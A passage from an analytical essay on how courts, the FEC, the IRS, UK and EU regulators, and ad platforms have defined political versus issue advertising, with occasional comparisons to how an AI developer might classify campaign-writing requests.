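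The majority then called the magic words test "functionally meaningless". Advertisers could easily evade it, and the evidence about candidates' ads suggested that advertisers would seldom use the words even if the law let them. The test therefore distinguished ads by style but did not separate campaigning from debate about issues.

The new definition also avoided the vagueness that had worried the *Buckley* Court. The justices found its conditions "easily understood and objectively determinable".

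The majority acknowledged but did not settle the dispute over what percentage of the ads covered by the law were genuine issue ads. The law's opponents had to show that it restricted a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it could properly regulate, and the majority thought the vast majority of ads in the period had an electoral purpose. It added that a corporation or union with a genuine issue ad could leave out the candidate's name or, in doubtful cases, pay for the ad through its political action committee.

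A group explaining a pension bill can usually follow that advice and leave out the local senator's name. But if a group wants viewers to press that senator before a vote in October, omitting the name would defeat much of the ad's purpose. The Court later narrowed the funding ban and then struck it down, as the judge in *Van Hollen v. Federal Election Commission* recounts, but the definition continued to trigger disclosure requirements.

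### A defence of the magic words

Apollonio and Carne, both political scientists, thought the Court had dismissed the old test too quickly. Groups that bought express advocacy had to report it, keep it separate from candidates' campaigns and pay for it with restricted funds. If issue ads worked just as well, an informed group would have no reason to accept these burdens, just as nobody would pay $2 for a product when an identical one beside it was $1.

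They compared the main groups that paid for express advocacy or issue ads in the 1998 election cycle and found five that paid for both. The American Medical Association spent about $1.76 million on express advocacy and $71,000 on issue ads, and the National Education Association and the National Right to Life Committee also spent far more on express advocacy. The groups using the magic words were not naive, since all five appeared in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the 100 most powerful interest groups, compared with only two of the fifteen groups listed as running issue ads alone.

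Carne also interviewed 24 people, including political consultants and interest group staff. Several said express advocacy let them be more direct. One political director complained that with issue advocacy "you can't really close the loop". Some groups ran issue ads from late spring and saved express advocacy for the weeks before the vote. Apollonio and Carne argue that candidates are a poor comparison for this reason. Candidates spend much of a campaign introducing themselves, and many face no serious opponent, so their ads may omit "vote for" even if the words are effective at the right moment.

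This is good evidence against the Court's remark that advertisers would seldom choose the words, but weaker evidence that the test separated campaigning from issue debate. The study lists roughly $10 million for each kind of spending, and the Sierra Club divided its money almost evenly between the two. The largest issue advertiser, the AFL-CIO union federation, spent $4.5 million on issue ads and nothing on independent express advocacy to the public, although it sent such appeals to its own members. The study's data also omit much of the spending on issue ads, which Annenberg estimated at $270 million or more for the same election cycle.

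Apollonio and Carne also traced thirteen groups that ran issue ads in the 1998 cycle. Nine had apparently disappeared by 2004, which they took as a sign that such groups were not early users of a better method. Some may instead have been temporary names for other organisations. Apollonio and Carne doubt this, because groups running issue ads in 1998 did not have to disclose anything and so had no need to hide. But sponsors still had reason to use a false name, because it hid their identity from viewers. A union official quoted in the Supreme Court's record said that an ad from a "Coalition to Make Our Voices Heard" worked better in some places than one from the AFL-CIO.

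### What the new line missed

The 2002 definition left out print and the internet. It would not have covered Harvey Furgatch's newspaper ad against President Carter or the Christian Coalition's letter about Newt Gingrich, although both could still count as express advocacy under the older rule. The Supreme Court accepted this limit because Congress had found a "torrent" of election ads on television and could deal with the most urgent problem first. It would be hard to check whether a chatbot's writing meets the same condition, because a user who asks for a thirty-second script may broadcast it, post it online or never use it.

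The dates left another opening, because a sponsor could run the Yellowtail ad unchanged 61 days before the general election as long as no primary was close. The justices saw this too, but any fixed period would leave a similar gap. They thought Congress had chosen a reasonable period because almost all the ads in the record had run in the last 60 days. An early ad may help a campaign less, though Lupia expected some groups to run their ads earlier to avoid the law.

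Lupia also expected groups to keep running ads close to elections but stop naming candidates. The Supreme Court recommended this to sponsors of genuine issue ads, but it works for sham ones as well. In a month when Montana's newspapers were full of reports about Yellowtail's unpaid child support, Citizens for Reform could have attacked politicians who preach family values but don't pay child support, and left viewers to work out whom it meant.

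The definition also excluded ads with small audiences. An ad attacking a House candidate was exempt if fewer than 50,000 people in the district could receive it, even if it plainly named the candidate and ran just before the election. The threshold made sense in 2002 because Congress was worried about mass broadcasting, but it would be a poor guide for ten thousand text messages, each written for one voter.

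## Wisconsin Right to Life: judging what an ad can reasonably mean

In July 2004 the anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life began running a radio ad set at a wedding. The pastor asks who is giving the bride away, and her father responds with tips on installing drywall. A narrator says that "sometimes it's just not fair to delay an important decision" and complains that a group of senators is using the filibuster, a way of preventing a vote by prolonging debate, against the president's federal judicial nominees. The narrator urges listeners to contact Senators Feingold and Kohl, tell them to oppose the filibuster, and visit BeFair.org. In a second radio ad, a loan officer keeps a couple waiting with a story about a fishing trip. A television version shows a man filling time by polishing his shoes.

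Russ Feingold was running for re-election. From 15 August, thirty days before the Wisconsin primary, the ads would count as electioneering communications. The 2002 law made it a crime for a corporation to pay for such communications from its general funds, as Wisconsin Right to Life was doing. The group sued two days after the first broadcast. The trial court refused an emergency order, and the group kept the ads off the air during the restricted period. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favour in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007), after two elections had passed.

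In *McConnell* the Court had upheld the funding ban as a whole, so far as it covered express advocacy or its "functional equivalent", but had not explained how to recognise an equivalent. Five justices now agreed that the ban could not constitutionally apply to these ads. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito set out a test and concluded that the ads were not equivalent to express advocacy. Justices Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas would have struck down the ban altogether. Lawyers follow the Roberts opinion because it decided the case on the narrower ground. The campaign finance lawyer James Bopp calls it "controlling" in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*.

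### The test

Under Roberts's version of the functional-equivalent test, a court may treat an ad like express advocacy only if it is "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation" except as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The government has to do more than show that an electoral reading is reasonable, or even the most natural one. If most listeners take an ad as an appeal for votes but a minority reasonably takes it as a request to lobby a senator, the ad is protected.

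Roberts also restricted the evidence that courts could use:

- **Content.** A court should look mainly at what the ad says. It may use "basic background information", such as whether Congress is considering the issue or soon will, but other context should seldom matter much.
- **Intent.** The sponsor's motives are irrelevant. Otherwise two groups could run identical ads at the same time and only one of them would be committing a crime.
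- **Effect.** A court should not ask whether the ad changed votes. That would require expert witnesses, and *Buckley* had already rejected judging speech by how listeners take it.
- **Discovery.** The parties should need little or no discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. In this case the defendants had questioned five of the group's staff and advisers under oath and obtained documents about its plans and finances.
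- **Doubt.** In a debatable case, "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor".

Roberts then applied the test to the three ads. They focused on a legislative issue, took a position on it, urged the public to agree, and asked people to contact officials about it. They did not mention an election, a candidacy, a political party or a challenger, and took no position on anyone's character, qualifications or fitness for office.

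Discovery is less of a concern for an AI developer, which already has the user's instructions. But if the developer refused an ad because the prompt asked for one "that will sink Feingold but looks like lobbying," it would still be treating identical ads differently based on how users asked for them, and users would soon learn to leave such statements out.

### Scalia's objection: speakers cannot predict the answer

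Scalia agreed that the group should win but thought the test was too vague. He thought many sponsors would say nothing rather than risk a felony prosecution on a guess about which readings a judge would find reasonable.

Scalia made the same complaint about the trial court's test, which had five factors: whether the ad described a current legislative issue, whether it referred to the candidate's record or position, whether it urged listeners to do anything besides contact the candidate, whether it promoted or attacked the candidate, and whether it mentioned the election or the candidate's party. The court did not say how much weight each factor should get. Scalia also doubted that anyone could apply the fourth consistently, asking, "Does attacking the king's position attack the king?"

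Scalia did think one proposal was clear. Wisconsin Right to Life had suggested protecting any ad that took a position on a current legislative matter and asked people to lobby a legislator about it, as long as the ad did not mention an election, party or challenger, or discuss the official's character or fitness. It could say that the official was wrong on the issue, but not "wrong for the office". Scalia wrote that even a group of college students could answer such questions consistently, an apparent dig at the student coders in the *Buying Time* studies. But he thought any rule clear enough to protect all genuine issue ads would also protect a large share of the ads that *McConnell* had allowed Congress to restrict. He concluded that the Court should overrule that part of *McConnell*.

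Roberts had two replies. The first was that resolving doubts in the speaker's favor makes an unclear boundary less dangerous, because the government loses the unclear cases. The second was that the test applied only to ads that already met the bright-line conditions of the 2002 law, so a group that left out the candidate's name or advertised in a newspaper did not have to worry about it. The second reply limits the problem considerably, but it doesn't help a group that wants to name a senator on television in October.

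Alito suggested that the Court could reconsider the test if it turned out to discourage speech. Scalia asked how anyone would find out, since nobody can count the ads that cautious sponsors never make. Similarly, an AI developer can count the requests its model refuses, but not the ones users never send because they expect a refusal.

### Souter's objection: sham issue ads would return

Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, thought the test required courts to ignore what any attentive voter in Wisconsin knew. The group's political action committee had spent $60,000 opposing Feingold in 1998. In 2004 it listed "Send Feingold Packing!" among its top election priorities and linked that goal to his stance on judges. Feingold's Republican challengers were attacking him on the same issue. The website named in the ads said that both senators had voted to filibuster "16 out of 16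 times". The ads started four days after the Senate began its summer recess. The group did not resume them after the election, although the dispute over judges continued into 2005.

Roberts gave an innocent explanation for most of this. Senators often go home during a recess to hear from constituents, so a recess is a sensible time to ask people to contact them. After the election, the debate had moved on to whether the Senate should change its rules. A group that campaigns against a senator keeps its right to lobby him. The ads never stated Feingold's position, and Roberts doubted that voters knew it. He cited a 2000 survey in which 85% of respondents could not name any House candidate in their district.

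That survey is weak evidence about a sitting senator's stand on a prominent campaign issue. Even Scalia thought the ad, in context, conveyed that Feingold was standing in the way of a vote. Souter was also right that a court could establish the facts he listed from public records, so the worry about intrusive discovery is a poor reason to exclude those facts. Roberts's better reason is that considering them would make the same words legal for a group with no history of campaigning but criminal for one that had opposed the senator before.

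Souter expected the test to bring back the magic words in practice. He found it "hard to imagine" Roberts ever ruling against an ad that lacked them. He also pointed out that Congress had written a backup definition into the 2002 law, in case courts rejected the main one. The backup covered ads that promoted or attacked a candidate and were "suggestive of no plausible meaning other than an exhortation to vote" for or against someone. Roberts's test was almost the same, so in Souter's view the Court had overruled *McConnell* on this point without admitting it.

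### The FEC's safe harbour and factors

The Federal Election Commission had to turn the opinion into instructions before the 2008 primaries. It took 27 written comments, heard fifteen witnesses, and in December 2007 adopted a regulation, 11 CFR 114.15, which it explained in the FEC's *Electioneering Communications* (2007). The regulation restated Roberts's test and added a safe harbour, a set of conditions that guaranteed an ad was lawful. Corporations and unions could pay for an ad if it met all three:

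- It did not mention an election, a candidacy, a party, an opposing candidate or voting by the general public.
- It took no position on a candidate's or officeholder's character, qualifications or fitness for office.
- It either focused on a legislative, executive or judicial matter and urged the candidate to act on it, or urged the public to adopt a position and contact the candidate, or it proposed a commercial transaction.

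An ad outside the safe harbour could still be lawful. The commissioners would first look for signs of express advocacy, meaning anything that broke one of the first two conditions. They would then look for content that suggested another purpose, such as lobbying on any public policy issue, selling something, or asking people to see a doctor. They would weigh the two and decide whether the ad could reasonably be read as non-electoral, resolving doubts in the sponsor's favour. They could consider only the ad itself and background facts that they could establish with little or no discovery.

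The FEC published worked examples, most of them based on real ads:

| Ad | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Right to Life's loan officer | Safe harbour | Lobbied on filibusters without mentioning the election or anyone's fitness |
| A Maine group's ad asking two senators to back a marriage amendment | Safe harbour | Criticised their past votes only as part of a discussion of the bill |
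| A car dealership owned by a candidate | Safe harbour | Sold cars |
| A candidate's message about women's heart disease | Lawful after weighing | Concerned no government matter, but asked viewers to look after their health |
| The 1996 ad on Congressman Ganske's environmental votes | Lawful after weighing | Hinted at corruption, but asked viewers to call him about pollution |
| The 1996 ad against Bill Yellowtail | Unlawful | Attacked his character and focused on no policy |
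| An ad comparing Congressman Charlie Bass with Arnie Arnesen on pensions | Unlawful | Compared "the candidates" and asked nobody to lobby either of them |

These results show that Souter was partly wrong. Neither the Yellowtail ad nor the pension ad told anyone to vote for or against a candidate, yet the FEC found both failed the test. Everyone who commented on the Yellowtail ad agreed with the FEC, although Scalia had thought Roberts's test arguably protected it.

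The Ganske result supports Souter's larger concern. The FEC accepted that the ad attacked the congressman's character by linking his votes to donations, but still allowed it because it asked viewers to call him about the environment. In 2003 the Court had said there was little difference between "vote against Jane Doe" and an ad that condemned Doe's record and told viewers to call her. Under the 2007 rule, a corporation could run an ad much like the second one just before an election, as long as it stayed on a policy issue.

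The pension ad is better evidence for Scalia's view. It said that Bass had voted to let companies put pension funds to other uses, that Arnesen backed a bill to protect them, and that viewers could call or visit a website to learn more. Most commenters saw an appeal to vote for Arnesen, but some thought it reasonable to read the ad as information about pensions. The FEC ruled that no such reading was reasonable. It was probably right about the ad's purpose, but if informed people disagree about whether a second reading is reasonable, a rule that decides close cases in the speaker's favor should arguably have protected the ad.

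The weighing stage added more uncertainty. The FEC said it could reject an ad that had no signs of express advocacy and some content suggesting another purpose, if it decided on balance that the ad could not reasonably be read as serving that purpose. Some commenters had predicted that this uncertainty would lead groups to treat the safe harbour as the real rule and stay inside it. Similarly, if an AI developer's usage policy guaranteed help with messages that ask an official to act on a bill, and left everything else to judgement, users would probably phrase many requests as messages about a bill.

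### Citizens United: the ban falls and disclosure survives

A harder case under the regulation arose in January 2008, when Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, released a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president. The group wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free to subscribers on demand within thirty days of primary elections, and to advertise it on television. The trial court found the film "susceptible of no other interpretation" than as a message against Clinton's candidacy, according to the text of the case in Open Casebook.

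In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the film was the functional equivalent of express advocacy. They also rejected several other narrow ways of exempting it, such as a special rule for video on demand. By five votes to four, they then struck down the ban on corporate spending for both express advocacy and electioneering communications. Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned mainly that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation, and that spending independent of a candidate does not give rise to corruption.

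But the Court ruled so broadly partly because the test was hard to apply. Kennedy complained that the FEC had turned an objective test into a two-part balancing test with eleven factors. The majority thought the rules had become so complicated that a cautious speaker would have to ask a government agency for permission before speaking.

The eleven factors seem to come from the lists in the weighing stage of the FEC's *Final rules and explanation for electioneering communications (2007)* (2008): five things an ad might mention, three judgements it might make about a candidate, and three kinds of content that suggest another purpose. The complaint was a little unfair to the FEC, because seven of those items came directly from Roberts's description of the Wisconsin ads, which he had used to explain an easy case. The FEC had to tell sponsors what would happen when an ad had some of the features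 and lacked others, which is hard to do without weighing them. The FEC's *Independent Expenditures and Electioneering Communications by Corporations and Labor Organizations* (2014) repealed the regulation because the ban it narrowed no longer existed.

Citizens United argued that disclosure rules, which require sponsors to identify themselves and report their spending, could apply only to express advocacy or its functional equivalent, the same limit that Roberts had placed on the ban. Eight justices disagreed and upheld the rules for the film and for three short ads promoting it, even though the ads could be seen as simply selling it. As the FEC summarised the ruling, the public has an "interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election".

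So the Court let disclosure rules cover more ads than the ban could. Covering a genuine lobbying ad by mistake does less harm under a disclosure rule, because the sponsor can still run the ad when it wants, which a ban would prevent, and only has to say who paid and file a report. Congress could therefore use a crude but predictable definition, based on the medium, the date and the candidate's name, so that nobody had to decide what the ad really meant.

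The FEC had already drawn this distinction in 2007. Wisconsin Right to Life had challenged only the funding ban, and the commissioners kept the reporting requirements for ads that the new regulation allowed corporations to fund. Some commenters objected that paperwork would deter small nonprofits and that donors wanted privacy. The FEC partly accommodated them by requiring corporations and unions to name only donors who had given at least $1,000 specifically to support such ads. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter on disclosure in *Citizens United*, thought naming donors exposed them to retaliation and would discourage them from giving. The majority said individual groups could seek an exemption.

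A developer could separate its measures in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 users each send a request that names a candidate in the month before an election, and 300 of those requests are ordinary lobbying. Refusing all 1,000 would deny help to 300 people the rule was not aimed at. Asking every user whether they work for a campaign, or reminding them about disclosure laws, would take those 300 people a few seconds each. The developer could use the question or reminder for everyone and refuse only the requests it had better reason to think harmful. The approach would fail if the step required of everyone became burdensome, for example if users had to upload identity documents before they could write to their senator.

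### The older FEC definition in court

*Citizens United* left the FEC's older definition of express advocacy, 11 CFR 100.22, in place. Part (b), which the FEC (1995) based on *Furgatch*, resembles Roberts's test because both depend on whether a message has another reasonable reading.

The resemblance helped the FEC defend part (b). The Fourth Circuit had earlier held it invalid but upheld it in 2012 in *The Real Truth About Abortion v. FEC*, brought by a group that wanted to run ads about Barack Obama's position on abortion. The judges reasoned that a test the Supreme Court had accepted for a criminal ban could not be too vague for rules that mainly required disclosure. The Tenth Circuit also upheld part (b) the following year, in *Free Speech v. FEC*.

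This reasoning is sound about the burden but omits a difference in scope. Roberts's test applied only to broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. Part (b) has no such limits, so it can apply to a leaflet or a website at any time of year, and more speakers have to work out whether their words have a second reasonable meaning.

*Free Speech* also showed how hard this judgment can be. The Wyoming group behind the case had asked the FEC in advance about a set of draft ads. The FEC needs votes from four of its six commissioners to issue an opinion. On several of the drafts, no answer got four votes, so the group still did not know whether it would have to report those ads as express advocacy.

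## Tax, European and platform rules that weigh context

Groups such as Wisconsin Right to Life also answer to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which considers much of the context that Roberts told courts to leave out. In January 2004, a month after *McConnell*, the IRS published Revenue Ruling 2004-6, which covers social welfare groups, unions and trade associations that are exempt from income tax. These organisations may try to influence elections, but if they pay from their general funds, they owe tax on the amount they spent or their net investment income, whichever is less.

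An ad that explicitly urges a vote always counts as electoral spending. For any other ad about public policy, the IRS considers "all the facts and circumstances". It lists six that suggest an electoral purpose:

- The ad identifies a candidate.
- It coincides with an election campaign.
- It targets voters in a particular election.
- It identifies the candidate's position on the issue.
- The issue has distinguished the candidate from rivals, either in the ad or in other public statements.
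- The ad is not part of an ongoing series of similar ads by the same group.

Five circumstances point the other way. One is the absence of anything on the first list. The others are that the ad names specific legislation or an outside event the group hopes to influence, that it coincides with such an event, that it presents the candidate solely as an official who can act on the matter, and that it names the candidate only among a bill's main sponsors.

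The IRS didn't say how much weight each circumstance carries, but it worked through six hypothetical ads. In one, a group opposed to the death penalty runs a television ad shortly before Governor H's re-election. The group cites countries that have abolished the death penalty, notes that H has supported it, and names people whose executions H could have stopped. It ends by asking viewers to demand a moratorium. No execution is scheduled, and the group has not run similar ads before. The IRS treats the cost of the ad as electoral spending.

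In a companion example, a group in another state runs a similar ad before every scheduled execution, and one execution falls just before Governor F's election. The ad also notes the governor's past support for the death penalty, but asks viewers to demand that he stop the execution. The IRS does not treat this ad as electoral, because the group regularly runs such ads and is trying to influence a real event whose date it did not choose.

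All six ads name a candidate, appear shortly before the election and target its voters, so other circumstances decide the results:

| Subject of the ad | Part of a series? | Timed to an outside event? | Electoral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police funding, naming two senators | Yes | No | No |
| A trade bill about to reach a vote | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Federal money for a hospital | No | No | Yes |
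| State school funding | No | No | Yes |
| The death penalty, with an execution scheduled | Yes | Yes | No |
| The death penalty, with no execution scheduled | No | No | Yes |

Anyone could reproduce these results by asking whether the group has been running similar ads and whether this one is timed to an event outside the group's control. If either answer is yes, the group owes no tax. But the IRS did not promise to decide real cases this way, and it said its lists were incomplete.

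The school funding ad shows that whether an ad counts as electoral can depend on things its sponsor doesn't control. The ad never mentions the governor's position, but the IRS counts it as electoral partly because the governor's opponent has been attacking a veto of a tax increase for schools. A group could write an ad in July and find by October that an opponent's speeches had changed the ad's tax treatment. Wisconsin Right to Life's filibuster ads might have had the same problem, since Feingold's challengers had also taken up the issue.

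Advocacy groups with differing politics objected to the ruling. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the facts-and-circumstances test "inherently vague", asked for a bright-line rule and warned of discriminatory enforcement. That fear seemed more realistic after the IRS admitted in 2013 that it had singled out some conservative groups' applications for extra scrutiny. Gun Owners of America complained that one of its alerts could meet three of the six electoral factors just by discussing a congressman, and all six if it included a legislative "target list". The trade bill example partly addresses this complaint because it protects an alert sent just before a vote, but it does not help a group that wants to build support before a vote is scheduled.

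Lawyers quoted in Tax Notes' *Attorneys Raise Concerns About Revenue Ruling on Advocacy Ads* found the phrase "targets voters in a particular election" ambiguous. The ruling's examples support their concern. The IRS says that a full-page ad in a state's large newspapers targets voters there, but the same would be true of nearly any attempt to reach a senator's constituents.

### A speech that names nobody

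Charities face a stricter rule and may not intervene in a candidate's campaign at all if they want to keep their tax exemption. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007) applies that ban to 21 situations and lists seven key factors for judging messages about issues. Most of the factors match the 2004 lists, but the IRS added two: whether the message refers to voting or an election, and whether it expresses approval or disapproval of a candidate's positions or actions.

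In the sixteenth situation, two candidates for a state senate seat disagree about paying for a mass transit project. A month before the election, the director of a community development charity gives a long speech at its annual dinner. The director mentions no candidate or party, but says that the district needs transit rather than highways and that listeners have the power to relieve congestion. The director ends by telling them to "use that power when you go to the polls". The IRS finds that the charity has intervened in the campaign, because listeners know which candidate supports transit.

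In the example two situations earlier, a university buys newspaper ads shortly before a primary. The ads name a senator who is running, say that he has opposed measures like a pending education bill, and ask readers to tell him to vote for the bill. The university has done nothing wrong, because the Senate is about to vote on the bill and education has not been an issue between the candidates.

Congress's 2002 definition would give the opposite results if both messages were television ads about federal candidates. It would cover the university's ad because the ad names the senator, but it would not cover the transit speech, which names no candidate. The IRS's approach therefore covers attacks on unnamed candidates that the 2002 definition misses, but only because officials may consider what listeners already know.

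### Britain's reasonable-person test

British law also covers some messages that name no party or candidate. Section 85 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* regulates spending on certain activities by campaigners other than the party they are helping. The spending counts if it "can reasonably be regarded as intended to promote or procure electoral success" for a party, for parties that hold a particular policy, or for candidates who share an opinion. Spending that appears intended to harm their rivals' chances also counts. A leaflet urging people to vote only for candidates who oppose a new runway could therefore be covered.

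Like Roberts's test, the British test does not require officials to find out what the campaigner privately wanted. But it decides mixed cases the other way, because under the British Act a second purpose is "immaterial" once the spending can reasonably be regarded as electoral. A request to call about pollution, which exempted the Ganske ad at the FEC, would not exempt a British campaign against one party's MPs.

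The consequences are lighter than a ban, so the rules' broader scope is easier to defend. The Electoral Commission's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a draft code of practice, explains that a group must notify the Commission before spending more than £10,000 on regulated activity. Groups that spend more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in another part of the UK, must also report their spending and donations. There is also an overall spending cap. Messages sent only to members or to people who signed up for them don't count as regulated activity.

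The Commission offers four factors to help campaigners apply the test: whether there is an explicit or implicit call to vote a certain way, the tone towards a party or group of candidates, the context and timing, and how a reasonable person would see the activity. The last factor restates the test, so it is little help to a campaigner who is unsure about the other three. The Commission also says that a campaign is unlikely to qualify if it makes no explicit or implicit call to voters, or if it is ongoing.

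The regulated period for a general election is the 365 days up to polling day. A prime minister can call an election at short notice, so the rules may cover money that a group spent months before anyone knew there would be one. To limit this problem, the Commission judges the activity as it would have looked at the time. Campaigners also have a defence if they followed the code in deciding whether their activity was regulated, which gives them some of the protection of a safe harbour.

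It has not removed the uncertainty. When the Commission consulted on guidance for the 2026 Scottish election, campaigners wanted a clearer distinction between trying to influence policy or politicians and trying to influence voters, according to a note published by the Scottish Parliament. The Commission responded with separate guidance that includes examples and case studies.

### The EU's definition

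The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) largely gives up on that distinction. It regulates paid messages about legislation together with paid messages about elections. Political advertising, in its definition, means preparing, placing, promoting, publishing, delivering or disseminating a message by any means. The work is normally paid for, done in-house or part of a political advertising campaign. The message must also meet one of these conditions:

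- It is by, for or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or an elected official, and is not purely private or purely commercial.
- It is "liable and designed to influence" an election or referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process, at EU, national, regional or local level.

The condition about political actors depends mainly on who is speaking, much as *Buckley* treated a candidate's own spending as campaign-related by definition. The condition about influence needs more judgement, because officials and advertising companies must consider all the message's features, including its content, sponsor, language, context, timing, means of distribution, target audience and objective. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, call for a "clear and substantial link" between the message and its potential to influence the vote or the law. Nobody may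 infer that link from the message's actual effect alone.

Suppose a cycling charity pays for online ads asking a city council to adopt a lower speed limit. No election is near and the ads name no politician. American election law would treat them as issue advocacy. In the EU they would probably be political advertising, because the council is making a binding rule for everyone in the city. The link to a pending decision would bring the ads under the EU regulation, whereas under the IRS rulings such a link helps the sponsor.

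The regulation allows such an ad, but the publisher must label it as political, identify the sponsor and the process it concerns, and publish a notice with details such as the amount paid. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as their political opinions. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU generally cannot buy ads about it.

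The regulation exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity, and editorial content unless a third party pays for it. The transparency rules also leave out unpaid user posts. But the word "preparation" could matter to AI developers. The regulation excludes purely ancillary services, including computer services and printing, on the ground that they have no direct influence on an ad's content. A chatbot that drafts the ad does influence its content, so a developer selling that service to a campaign might find the exemption hard to claim.

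### Google and Meta leave the European market

The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. By then Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online ads, had stopped carrying political ads in the EU. Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the definition of political advertising could cover such a wide range of issues that Google would struggle to identify the ads reliably at scale. Google also cited the lack of reliable data on local elections across 27 countries and the risk that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta called the requirements "unworkable" and also objected to the limits on how advertisers could reach their audiences.

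Google's complaint about the definition is partly fair, as the cycling ad suggests. But both companies still have to classify ads after leaving the market, because they can't refuse political ads without recognising them. The EU wrote a broad definition to decide which ads need a label, and Google now uses it to decide which ads to refuse, including paid promotions on YouTube. A charity whose ad falls just inside the definition can't run it, though the regulation would only have required the charity to identify itself. PPC Land's *Google restricts EU political ads to official communications only* describes the narrow category that Google still accepts.

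Civil liberties groups warned in Liberties' *Joint Civil Society Statement* that Google's decision would restrict citizens' access to diverse political debate. The German journalist Ingo Dachwitz (2026) blamed Meta and Google more directly in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, arguing that they had made a calculated choice to abandon political ads when they could have followed the new rules.

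Parties have moved to unpaid posts. Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) reported that the Estonian party Isamaa planned to invest in content that people would share before the next parliamentary election. Its secretary-general thought unpaid posts could work better than ads, and mentioned the popularity of one party figure's gardening and cooking videos. Isamaa may have less to lose from the ban than its rivals, since it and its candidates spent €35,000 on Meta's platforms in the last month before the 2023 election, against about €75,000 for the Conservative People's Party.

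The same question of who loses came up in Germany. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), Who Targets Me, which tracks online political ads, looked at spending before the 2025 federal election, when parties and other political actors bought about €14 million of ads in three months. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much and the CDU and SPD each about five times as much. Who Targets Me concludes that the ads' disappearance probably helped shape the 2026 result in the state of Saxony-Anhalt.

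The figures show which parties lost a tool they had relied on, but not how many votes it would have won them, and the AfD's growth has many other possible causes. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, found that campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without the ads, but also more dependent on recommendation algorithms that reward populism. Even so, an AI developer whose model refuses to write campaign material for anyone should expect a similar problem. The refusal will most hurt the campaigns that relied on the model, and they may not be spread evenly across the parties.

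### Twitter's ban and the trouble with causes

Private companies had been writing their own definitions of political advertising for years. In October 2019 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced a worldwide ban on political ads, including issue ads, arguing that politicians should earn an audience rather than buy one. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that an oil company could still advertise its products and image while environmental groups could not pay to answer it.

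Twitter tried to meet this objection in the policy it published in November. It banned ads from candidates, parties and officials, and ads by others that advocated for or against a candidate, an election measure, a law or a regulation. It allowed "cause-based" ads about matters such as the environment and social equity if their main goal was not a political or legislative outcome, but it restricted how narrowly advertisers could target them.

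That did not fully answer Warren. A group could pay to tell people that forests were disappearing, but not to ask them to support a bill protecting forests. An oil company could advertise its investment in wind power and, without mentioning a bill, still improve its standing with the legislators who would vote on it. The rule favoured sponsors who could gain from a general impression over those who needed a specific decision. Twitter relaxed its restrictions on cause-based ads in the United States in January 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and let American candidates and parties advertise again that August.

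### Meta's topics and Google's exemption

Meta relies on disclosure in most countries. Its policy, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, requires advertisers to be authorised before running such ads. Meta's American list of social issues includes civil and social rights, crime, the economy and education (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*). Even with a bright-line list of topics, someone has to decide whether a tutoring company's ad about falling test scores concerns education policy or tutoring. The ad need not involve a candidate or election, so Meta's category, like the EU's, includes much of what American law calls issue advocacy.

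Before the 2026 midterms, Meta also used this category for a temporary ban, blocking new ads about social issues, elections or politics in the United States from 27 October until the end of election day, 3 November. Greenwood (2026) explains in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know* that Meta has done this in every election cycle since 2020, because opponents have too little time to contest new claims in the final days.

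An ad could keep running if Meta had shown it at least once before the deadline. Advertisers could pause and restart it or change its budget, but could not change its text, images or targeting. The rule was easy to check, though Meta's systems could take up to 24 hours to record the first showing. Campaigns could also prepare for it easily by writing ads for several possible news stories, showing each one once, pausing them all, and restarting whichever suited the final week. A misleading ad from 26 October could stay up, and whoever it attacked could not buy a new ad on Facebook to rebut it.

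Google requires US election advertisers to verify their identity, but in November 2026 it exempted certain ads that feature a candidate or officeholder (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Adds Commercial Exemptions To US Election Advertising Policy*). The person must appear solely in connection with an established government programme, or as a business owner, employee or agent selling something. The ad must not refer to the person's office, party or campaign.

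The FEC had reached a similar result in 2007 with its example of a car dealership owned by a candidate. Google and the FEC each had a fairly clear rule that covered too many ads, and each added a distinction to it instead of asking reviewers to weigh everything about an ad. This leaves a modest loophole, because a candidate who owns a dealership can appear in car ads all through October and become better known to voters without going through Google's election checks.

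### How accurately the platforms apply their rules

A platform can write a careful definition and still apply it badly. The most detailed evidence, now several years old, comes from *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), which examined 33.8 million ads, about 4.2 million of them political, from 215,030 advertisers. Advertisers were supposed to declare their political ads, and Facebook tried to detect the ones they had not declared. The researchers checked Facebook's detections and looked for undeclared ads it had missed, especially from pages that clearly belonged to political actors.

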